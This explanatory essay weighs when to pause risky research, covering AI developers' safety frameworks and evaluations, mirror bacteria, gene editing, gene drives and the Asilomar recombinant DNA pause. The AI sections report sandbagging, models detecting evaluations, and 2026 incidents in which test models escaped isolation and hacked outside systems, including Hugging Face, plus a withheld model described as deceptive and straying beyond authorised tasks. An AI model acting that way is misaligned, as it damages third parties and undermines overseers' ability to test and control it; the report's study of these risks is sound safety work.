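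Results from computer-based work are quite different. In a 2026 study described by Chan and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the tasks and participants differ. But the results are consistent with AI helping much more with planning and analysis than with manual skill. Some researchers dispute how much protection the need for manual skill offers. One analysis argues that people overestimate how hard these skills are to learn, and reports that current models can accurately guide someone through re-creating a live virus.

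Trials are also slow. By the time Active Site had recruited novices, run the experiments and analysed the results, companies had released better models. A developer deciding about next month's release usually has only the quicker tests and must guess how a trial would turn out.

### Acting before the danger is certain

Anthropic had to make this kind of guess in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a release if either the model was far enough below the danger threshold for ordinary safeguards to be enough, or the company had introduced a stronger set called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Since 2024 the company had also required positive evidence that a model was far enough below the threshold, so the stronger safeguards applied if the evidence was unclear.

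Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the capability threshold requiring ASL-3 safeguards, but could not rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model. It released the model with those safeguards on 22 May.

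These protections were meant to make the model harder to steal and harder to use for weapons. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous answers. When Anthropic tested such classifiers on an earlier model, the success rate of attempts to get around its restrictions fell from 86 to 4.4 percent. The share of harmless requests the model refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running it took about 24 percent more computing power.

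The earlier example of a research funder shows why cheap safeguards are worth having even when danger is unlikely. There, a catastrophe cost 10,000 units, and waiting was worthwhile only if the chance of one was above 1 in 400. Suppose safeguards cost 2 units and prevent 80 percent of catastrophes without any delay. They are then worthwhile if the chance is above

2 ÷ (0.8 × 10,000) = 0.00025,

or 1 in 4,000. A company can reasonably introduce such safeguards on much weaker evidence than it would need to cancel a model.

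This was a proportionate precaution in Steel's sense, and it shows that a developer can act on suspicion without stopping its work. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready and gave up little. Anthropic also set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed its security standard so that ASL-3 no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insider. It reasoned that misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of people getting around the restrictions than from theft by an employee. That may be correct, but the timing makes the change harder to trust.

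The approach also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If a company makes a model available for download, users can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the copies back.

### What the tests can miss

A test shows only that a model can do at least as well as it did that day. Evaluators may fail to bring out abilities that a determined user would find. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This can make a large difference. If a model solves a problem on 10 percent of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is

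1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

A test that allows one attempt would therefore badly underestimate the danger from someone who can try ten times and recognise the right answer.

A model may also do worse on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it will either find a way to draw out the hidden ability or make the most pessimistic assumption its evidence allows. But evaluators must first suspect sandbagging before they can do either.

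A model is more likely to mislead evaluators if it can tell when they are testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can do this. Given one record of a test and one of ordinary use, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. This makes good behaviour during a test less reassuring, though it doesn't show that models behave differently when they recognise one. Anthropic now says it cannot guarantee to keep risk low from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. One reason is that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

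Tests also become useless as models improve. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability. Once every new model passes, evaluators need a harder test to measure how much more the models can do. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

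METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar weaknesses when it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm and only to a lesser extent because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would believe.

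This is worrying because the main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will disappear as models improve. METR could not have reached its view of the monitoring from the public version alone, which shows the value of letting outsiders see confidential evidence.

### When a test causes harm

To measure what a model could do for an attacker, evaluators may have to remove its safeguards and give it realistic tools. In July 2026, models in one such internal test of hacking ability at OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. The models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

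Other developers had similar incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins during tests.

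These incidents resemble laboratory accidents, in which people studying a danger release it. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may be dangerous in real use. The incidents reveal another problem with test recognition, which is that a model may do real damage if it mistakes a real situation for a test and assumes nothing is at stake.

Stricter isolation is the obvious remedy, and in October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. However, isolation makes a test less realistic, so the model may recognise the test more easily and evaluators may learn less about how the model would behave outside it. Isolation is still the better choice for testing the most dangerous abilities, because an escape would be much worse than a somewhat less accurate measurement.

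### Promises to stop

Until 2026, Anthropic was firmly committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, it announced a complete rewrite of this policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. The argument has some merit, but every company in the race could use it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

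Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that its model is safe. The second is when all the leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both commitments cover only models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A model that crossed only the biological weapons threshold would trigger neither commitment, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause at any time and would strongly consider doing so.

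Google DeepMind requires the risk to be acceptable before it releases a model that could help with biological weapons, but it does not require safeguards against misuse before using the model internally or developing it further. Its first framework, from 2024, said the company would pause development or deployment, or take other measures, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the 2026 version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement.

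On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the higher of its two thresholds, in hacking rather than biology. OpenAI's framework still calls for a halt in this situation until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, but let other work continue.

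OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a broader slowdown. After the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for successful results. At the time of publication, the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its more capable models. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alarm is false, they should pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models.

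By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the higher threshold, and its *Path to Astra* set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. So the company slowed down, at considerable expense, but did not stop all development of Astra. It also decided for itself which safeguards were adequate. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected that the framework left unclear how much assurance would be enough.

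Later that month OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company would not release it in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

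This is the clearest recent case of test results stopping a release at a major developer. OpenAI's loss was limited, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also concerned the model's behaviour rather than a capability threshold, so it is not direct evidence that a company would withhold a well-behaved model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens.

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and withheld a model, while Anthropic weakened its written commitment to stop. Published promises appear to be a poor guide to what companies will do under pressure. OpenAI is now moving its checks earlier. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Checking during training makes sense because, over the summer, models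 did damage before anyone had released them.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the state can't enforce a promise to stop once the company has removed it.

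The European Union's AI Act imposes more general duties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

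These laws have already affected what companies examine. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European code. It sets risk levels for harmful manipulation, among other dangers, although manipulation is not one of the three categories the company's main framework tracks.

Neither law sets a level of biological ability at which a developer must stop training. Complying with them may not make a model safe. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the European code and partly on the California law, and said it did not believe this framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

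## Where can limits be set so that other research continues?

The scientists who warned about mirror life said clearly that nobody should build a mirror organism, but they said less about the steps towards one. Making a mirror bacterium would first require mirror proteins, mirror DNA, a working mirror ribosome and something to enclose them, and most of these parts have other uses. A ban on the finished organism leaves it unclear which parts chemists may make.

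In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) point out that people could read a ban on creating mirror bacteria as permitting every step until making one has become almost trivial, or as forbidding anything that could someday help someone make one. The second reading could stifle much of biochemistry. Two of the five authors, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had led the US project to build mirror cells, but all five agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria.

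The easiest limit to set is on research that openly aims at mirror life, but it would change little because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has that aim any more. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The Biologist that asking people not to do such research was "a simple ask". Several groups are trying to build synthetic ribosomes for unrelated reasons, and their success would bring a mirror cell closer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that people still needed to discuss which enabling technologies to control, and how.

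### What makes a good stopping point

Evans and colleagues picture research as a slippery slope, with basic biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. They want to put barriers across the slope at decision points, which are stages fixed in advance where research stops until someone has reassessed its risks and benefits. Work above the barrier continues. After the reassessment, people can keep the barrier where it is or move it to the next suitable place further down.

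A limit is useful only if people can tell when someone has crossed it. Evans and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal to allow human gene editing for serious diseases but not for others. Everyone agrees that sickle cell disease is serious, but people disagree about deafness and extreme shortness, so regulators could approve one doubtful case after another without ever clearly breaking the rule. The US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research has a similar weakness because it depends on what reviewers consider a "substantial risk".

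The barrier should also mark a difference that people care about. Some scientists make embryos that combine human and animal cells. It would be hard to justify limiting this work to animals below a certain level of intelligence, for example by allowing rats but not pigs, because intelligence varies by degrees.

Finally, the limit has to be set well short of the danger. In BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Sebastian Oehm, co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, warns against drawing a line just before the final bad outcome, because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk.

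These requirements can conflict. A limit on releasing a living mirror bacterium would be extremely clear and have obvious moral weight, but it would come too late to be useful. An earlier limit is safer but blocks more valuable research.

### Five places to stop on the way to mirror life

Evans and colleagues suggest five possible barriers, from the earliest to the latest.

| Stop before anyone makes | What this would prevent | What it would cost |
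|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome from scratch | Every later step, since a mirror ribosome would build on this work | A better understanding of how cells make proteins, and more powerful protein drugs |
| A mirror ribosome | A cell that can make its own mirror proteins | A faster way to make mirror drugs |
| A membrane or wall around mirror machinery | Anything that could be called a mirror cell | Research on enclosed mirror systems |
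| A mirror cell that can reproduce in the laboratory | Uncontrolled growth | Little, because few people would want a cell that could never reproduce |
| A mirror cell that can reproduce outside the laboratory | Spread through the environment | Almost no research, but safety would depend on a safeguard that might fail |

The first barrier is the safest, but it would stop many biologists who have no interest in mirror molecules. The last two would let scientists build most or all of a mirror cell, and safety would then depend on the cell being unable to reproduce or to survive outside the lab. Adamala and colleagues had already rejected safeguards of this kind as too easy to defeat. The membrane is a clearer line, since a cell must have an enclosure. But by the time anyone reached it, scientists and companies would have invested heavily in going further.

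Evans and colleagues think the mirror ribosome could serve as the forbidden step for now. Scientists could still make any other mirror component, because the parts could not become a living cell without a ribosome. At the National Academies' 2025 workshop on mirror biology, Andy Ellington also thought this might be the right place for a limit. He worried that a mirror ribosome could become part of a self-copying mixture of molecules, which someone could then put inside a membrane. Other participants noted that major technical obstacles might still remain between a ribosome and a living cell, according to the National Academies.

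Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one used to manufacture drugs outside cells if nobody ever put it into a cell. This would preserve much of the medical benefit, but the limit would then apply to using the ribosome instead of making it. A limit on use is harder to check, because the permitted and forbidden uses both start with a mirror ribosome.

It may also be harder than Evans and colleagues suggest to tell whether someone has made a mirror ribosome. A natural ribosome has more than 50 proteins folded together with long strands of RNA, and Oehm says nobody has made a synthetic one that works efficiently enough for a cell. A laboratory might produce something slow and incomplete that can join only a few amino acids. A rule would have to specify how well the device must work to count as a mirror ribosome.

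Another possible limit is on the length of mirror DNA. Participants in a roundtable held by Britain's Government Office for Science in January 2025 suggested a limit that would prevent anyone from making a whole mirror genome but allow short strands, such as those that might work as drugs by binding to a target in the body. Such strands are usually less than 100 units long, while the smallest genome that biologists have built for a free-living cell has about 531,000 pairs of units. A limit somewhere between these lengths would allow most drug research to continue. It might restrict the use of long mirror DNA for storing data, but companies that make DNA could apply it without judging a customer's intentions.

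### The people who will not stop

*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply to Evans and colleagues in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, accepts that decision points would help legitimate researchers decide what to do. But it argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe would ignore them. They cannot currently do the long and expensive foundational research themselves, so the way to stop them is to avoid doing it for them. The reply therefore calls for a "firebreak", meaning that permitted research would stop far enough short of a mirror organism that nobody with bad intentions could close the gap.

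This is a serious objection to stopping at the mirror ribosome. The line would be clear, but if scientists perfected every other component while they waited, a mirror ribosome might be almost the only thing missing from a mirror cell.

A rough calculation shows why the distance matters. Suppose that each group able to complete the remaining steps has a 1 percent chance per decade of doing so. If five groups are able to, the chance that at least one does is

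1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.05.

If 50 groups are able to, it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39.

Honest research can increase the number of groups able to complete dangerous work, even if every honest researcher stops at the agreed limit. One published estimate put the cost of making a mirror bacterium at about half a billion dollars. If researchers stopped with $400 million of work left, very few organisations could finish it. But costs fall as ordinary biotechnology improves. If they halved every three years, the remaining work would cost only $12.5 million after 15 years, even if nobody did any more research on mirror molecules. Regulators would therefore have to keep measuring the remaining cost and might have to move the limit to an earlier stage of research.

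A wide firebreak would block some useful science, a possible loss that the reply from RAND accepts. The loss seems justified for steps that have little use except in building a mirror cell. The case for blocking a mirror ribosome is weaker, because it could have large medical benefits and nobody knows how much easier it would make the remaining work on a cell. That should be measured before anyone decides to allow one.

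Decision points may also help honest researchers notice dangers they would otherwise miss. A University of Minnesota geneticist, who wrote another reply in the same issue, had worked on mirror cells and found the project thrilling. Solving one part of a large problem had not prepared the geneticist to think about ecology or human health. Other people had to present the evidence, and the geneticist feels lucky that they did so in time. A compulsory stop would give specialists from other fields a set time to ask questions.

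### Gene editing and the births of 2018

The best-known line of this kind separates somatic from germline editing of human genes. Somatic editing changes cells in the body of an existing person, while germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so later generations can inherit the change. Evans and colleagues consider this line an excellent barrier because almost anyone can understand it. Most European countries have written it into law, and researchers have used somatic editing, which is permitted, to develop treatments for sickle cell disease.

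Evans and colleagues overstate the barrier's success when they say it has held for 50 years. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited and implanted. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV.

A year earlier, a National Academies committee had set out when clinical trials of germline editing might be acceptable. It required a compelling need to treat a serious disease or disability, extensive laboratory work, no reasonable alternative and strict oversight. Any edit should also restore roughly normal gene function. He Jiankui's experiment fell far short of these conditions, since the embryos had no disease to correct and there are other ways to prevent HIV infection. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

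The line did not stop someone determined to cross it, but it made the violation obvious, so other scientists did not have to debate for years whether a new medical treatment had gone slightly too far. Alta Charo, a law professor who co-chaired the 2017 committee, thinks the experiment might have been prevented if national regulators, scientific academies and professional societies had cooperated more closely and shared concerns about work in their own countries. She also says the case showed how hard it is to define what to watch for.

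The damage from this violation was limited to the children and possibly their descendants, because the edited genes could not spread through the population like an infection. A barrier that works nearly all the time may therefore be good enough for germline editing, but a single violation involving an organism that reproduces by itself and cannot be recalled might be enough for a catastrophe.

Charo also cautions against assuming that one step will always lead to the next. In the 1990s, when doctors began testing embryos for genetic conditions, some people predicted that parents would widely use the tests to choose trivial traits. That did not happen, partly because the tests require in vitro fertilisation, which is expensive and unpleasant. If the obstacles between a mirror ribosome and a living cell turned out to be very large, they might slow people down in the same way, but only until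 someone overcame them.

Badly written definitions can also restrict more than anyone intended. Charo recalls that some early bans on human cloning covered laboratory work on cells, although the worry was about cloned babies. Some bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s defined a fetus so broadly that the definition included fertilised eggs. A ban on "mirror life" could similarly restrict drug development if it did not distinguish molecules from organisms that reproduce.

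### Gene drives and testing in phases

A gene drive spreads a genetic change through a wild population. It might damage an ecosystem, but it could also reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. A permanent ban on gene drives could therefore do a lot of harm.

In 2016 another National Academies committee proposed testing gene drives in phases. As Evans and colleagues describe it, researchers would study modified mosquitoes in containment, then run field trials, and then monitor the insects after a release. At each stage they would reassess the results and could stop. In Kaebnick and colleagues' *Precaution and governance of emerging technologies* (2016), members and staff of the committee defended the plan as a form of precaution and compared it to "a route with flashing red lights, checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades".

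They also wanted each precaution to address a specific concern. For example, a gene drive might cause unexpected changes in the insect's own genome or have unwanted effects on other species. Researchers can learn a good deal about the first problem from contained experiments, but much less about the second. People may also disagree about which effects are "unwanted", and more data alone will not settle that.

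Dividing research into phases works best if each phase provides evidence about the next and people can still turn back afterwards. The early stages of gene drive research meet both conditions well, but the first release may not, because the drive is meant to spread. The decision to leave containment therefore matters much more than the other decisions, and researchers should have to meet a higher standard of evidence before making it.

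Engineers may be able to make the decision to release a gene drive less final. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency has run a programme to develop gene drives that people can slow, stop or reverse. Charo compares such controls to nets around a trampoline, which let people jump higher. The analogy holds only if the controls still work in wild insects after many generations. Mirror bacteria are less suited to phased field trials, because even a small release could cause the catastrophe that the trial was meant to rule out.

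### Superintelligence, where nobody agrees on the line

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported such development and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 71,000 people have signed. The institute says that useful AI tools could still help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

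This definition is hard to use as a limit because it describes a finished system. A biologist can tell, at least roughly, whether a laboratory has built a mirror ribosome, but AI developers know of no single component whose absence would guarantee that a model is not superintelligent. A company could therefore build a superintelligent model without knowing it and find out only from tests afterwards.

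The AI policy analyst Dean Ball objected that he could not see how existing research would continue under a rule that applied until superintelligence was shown to be safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people can call for a rule before defining its terms, as they did when they demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules were much easier to put into practice. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and defends the statement, which he signed. He takes it to cover only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

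Tegmark is right about a petition, whose purpose may be to show how many people share a view, but an enforceable law needs a definition. Child labour laws eventually used ages, which suggests that an arbitrary number can work. But setting a working age six months too low does limited harm, while setting a limit on AI slightly too high could have irreversible results.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, show what a numerical limit might look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty uses the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a substitute for danger:

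- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

People could keep using existing models, but the upper limit on training is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

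The number of operations is fairly clear, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could count. It has no moral weight of its own, and its distance from the danger is unknown. That distance would also shrink as methods improved. Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a third as much computing each year. After three years, a legal run could produce a model that would need

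3³ = 27

times the limit today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms. They want these restrictions to be narrow, but an improvement that makes training cheaper for a medical model may do the same for a more general one. This is close to Ball's worry.

A better limit might be based on abilities. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, since that could lead to very rapid improvement. This ability is clearly connected to the danger, but Anthropic has admitted that judging whether its own models have crossed such a threshold is partly subjective. Computing power is easier to measure but only loosely related to the risk. It would make sense for developers to measure both, using the amount of computing power to decide which models need the closest tests.

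### Safer ways to answer the same question

When a limit blocks one experiment, researchers can often still investigate the question behind it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who served on the US biosecurity board during the bird flu controversy, suggested at the National Academies workshop that reviewers first ask whether a risky experiment addresses a problem whose solution would clearly benefit humanity. He suggested they then ask whether a less dangerous approach could answer the same question, and whether the work can be done safely and securely.

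A weaker strain of a virus may not behave like the dangerous one, so results from it could be misleading. Using a substitute may also take much longer or require many more repetitions, which matters if people need the answer quickly. Imperiale still thinks the ferret experiments were justified by the importance of the question they addressed, though he treats the decision to publish them as a separate matter.

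Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that these questions were not enough if the risk was "ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify an experiment with a clear risk of that kind. His approach is more useful for the many less dangerous projects.

Mirror biology has an unusually good substitute for the dangerous experiment. To learn how an antibiotic would affect mirror bacteria, researchers can test the drug's mirror image on ordinary bacteria, without making mirror ones. Influenza researchers have no equivalent, because a harmless virus is not an exact mirror image of a dangerous one.

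### Putting protection first

Some research can make a dangerous technology less harmful before it exists. Participants in Britain's roundtable noted that current systems for detecting biological threats would miss mirror life because they recognise only molecules with the natural handedness. Nield reports that in November 2026, researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham proposed a way to detect it. They would add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists, which can reveal the handedness of the molecules. Using several probes together might reduce false alarms.

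The proposed detector for mirror cells is still untested, but the team can develop it without building a mirror organism. They can begin with ordinary cells and work out how the signal from mirror cells would differ. The detector also would not help anyone build a mirror organism.

Bostrom has argued since 2002 that people should influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against the dangerous ones. He calls this differential technological development. Nobody needs to know whether a dangerous technology can be prevented forever, because a delay is valuable if it gives the protection time to arrive first. For example, if a detector for mirror bacteria takes 10 years to develop and the bacteria become possible in 15, starting now would leave five years to spare. Starting in 10 years would leave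 the world without a detector for the first five years of the danger.

The main objection is that protective and dangerous research are often hard to separate. The ferret experiments might have helped both disease surveillance and an attacker. An AI model that finds security flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. Mirror phages might kill mirror bacteria, but making them would require long mirror DNA and many mirror proteins. A mirror cell requires these too, so a programme to make the phages could also complete much of the work needed to make the bacteria.

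This objection applies most strongly to research that has to create or closely imitate the threat. It applies less to detectors, air filters and better laboratory containment, which offer little to an attacker. A filter traps particles physically, so it would work on a mirror bacterium even if nobody knew how the organism behaved. Funders could start with this kind of protection and review defensive projects such as mirror phages as if they were dangerous research.

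### Learning about a danger without creating it

Limits are easier to set well if people know how dangerous the thing being restricted would be, but the experiment needed to find out may create the danger. Participants in Britain's roundtable concluded that people would not understand many of the risks of mirror life unless it existed. They also thought that stopping all research would leave Britain less able to manage those risks.

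The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has tried to find questions that scientists can answer safely. By February 2026 it had drawn up a list, backed by grants, that included how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The proposed experiments don't require anyone to develop technology that would help create a mirror organism.

The experiments could be informative because the answers are in dispute. The centre's computer simulations suggested that few existing antibiotics would work. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, replies that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He also says that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Other specialists consider it well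 established that these chains provoke little or no response. Researchers could test these claims with isolated molecules.

Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system. You expect a test on mirror components to find almost no response 90 percent of the time if the bacteria would escape, and 40 percent of the time if they would not. If the test finds almost no response, the chance that they would escape rises to

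(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69.

If it finds a strong response, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.14.

These figures are invented, but they show that an imperfect test can change a reasonable person's mind a good deal. A reassuring result still wouldn't justify building mirror bacteria, because the benefits would remain small and the organisms might spread in places where no immune system could stop them. But it could justify allowing more work on mirror ribosomes. An alarming result would support setting the limit at an earlier stage of research.

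Safe experiments will leave some questions open, such as how a whole mirror organism would evolve or compete in the wild. They may also confirm that something would make an effective weapon, which could interest people who had dismissed it. Reviewers should therefore ask how much each experiment's result might change a decision, how much closer the experiment would bring the danger, and who else would learn from it. The proposed tests on isolated mirror molecules do well by these standards, but making a mirror bacterium to see whether it was dangerous would fail them.

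### What would have to be true to lift a limit

A pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. After an international summit on human gene editing in 2015, the organising committee advised against heritable editing until there was a "societal consensus", but did not define the term. Charo calls such a moratorium a veiled prohibition. The 2017 committee set much more specific conditions, though some scientists thought they were strict enough to amount to a ban too.

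The superintelligence statement has the same problem as the 2015 advice. A "broad scientific consensus" might mean 60 percent of AI researchers or 95 percent, and researchers who work for AI companies might or might not count. The vague wording may have helped attract signatures, but a government could not use it to decide whether to lift the prohibition.

A condition for lifting a limit on research must name the evidence required, and people must be able to obtain that evidence without doing the restricted research. Otherwise, the limit is permanent, and its supporters should openly defend it as permanent instead of presenting it as a pause.

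The rule should also specify who judges the evidence. Evans and colleagues want a wider public to help decide which benefits and risks matter, with experts working out what those values imply for particular experiments. Charo points out that the United States has tended to allow a new technology until someone justifies forbidding it, while European countries more often want to assess the risks first. Countries will therefore apply an international rule differently if it doesn't specify what happens when the evidence is mixed. Keeping the limit is the safer default when the harm would be irreversible.

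Someone also has to be responsible for reviewing the limits. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told The Biologist that many people think it is too early to regulate mirror life, and asked what signs would show when that had changed. Regulators could use the same signs to decide when to tighten a limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants international guardrails in place well before mirror life becomes possible, so somebody has to track how far away it is.

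For a mirror ribosome, the rule might require independent laboratories to test an agreed set of mirror components for immune responses, and a separate group to estimate how much more work it would take to get from the ribosome to a living mirror cell. A panel that included immunologists, ecologists and members of the public could review the results every three years. If the results were good enough, the panel could allow mirror ribosomes for making drugs outside cells while still forbidding anyone to enclose one in a membrane. If the remaining work later became much cheaper, the permission would lapse until the panel met again.

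## What happened when research was paused?

Scientists or governments have paused some biology research at least four times since 1974. Researchers called two of these four pauses themselves, and the US government imposed the other two by withholding funding. None of the four began with conditions for ending the pause as specific as those suggested above for mirror ribosomes.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

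In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy it. This technique, called recombinant DNA, worried some of the people who used it. They worked with a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if it acquired genes from a cancer virus and then infected someone.

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Berg's group could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

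The letter also called for an international meeting. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that the research should continue under stringent guidelines, which influenced the rules NIH later wrote, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main idea was to match the containment to the estimated danger. Scientists could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones required a more secure laboratory, bacteria too weak to survive outside it, or both. A few were too dangerous to do with the containment then available.

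NIH issued its rules in 1976, and over the next few years scientists tested some of the original fears. In one set of experiments, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. NIH loosened the rules in steps, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Scientists had engineered bacteria to produce human insulin by 1978, and regulators approved the insulin as a medicine in 1982. The pause had delayed the work it covered by about seven months, though some experiments then had to wait longer for suitable laboratories.

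### Two readings of Asilomar

Berg later argued that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves, before companies had much at stake. Researchers went on to do an enormous number of recombinant DNA experiments with no known harm to public health. On this reading, Asilomar is a model of self-restraint. The pause was short and covered only certain experiments, and the rules that replaced it could be relaxed as evidence came in.

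The other reading starts with two topics the organisers left off the agenda, biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study science and society, have argued that by treating the issue as one of laboratory safety, the scientists also decided what everyone else could debate.

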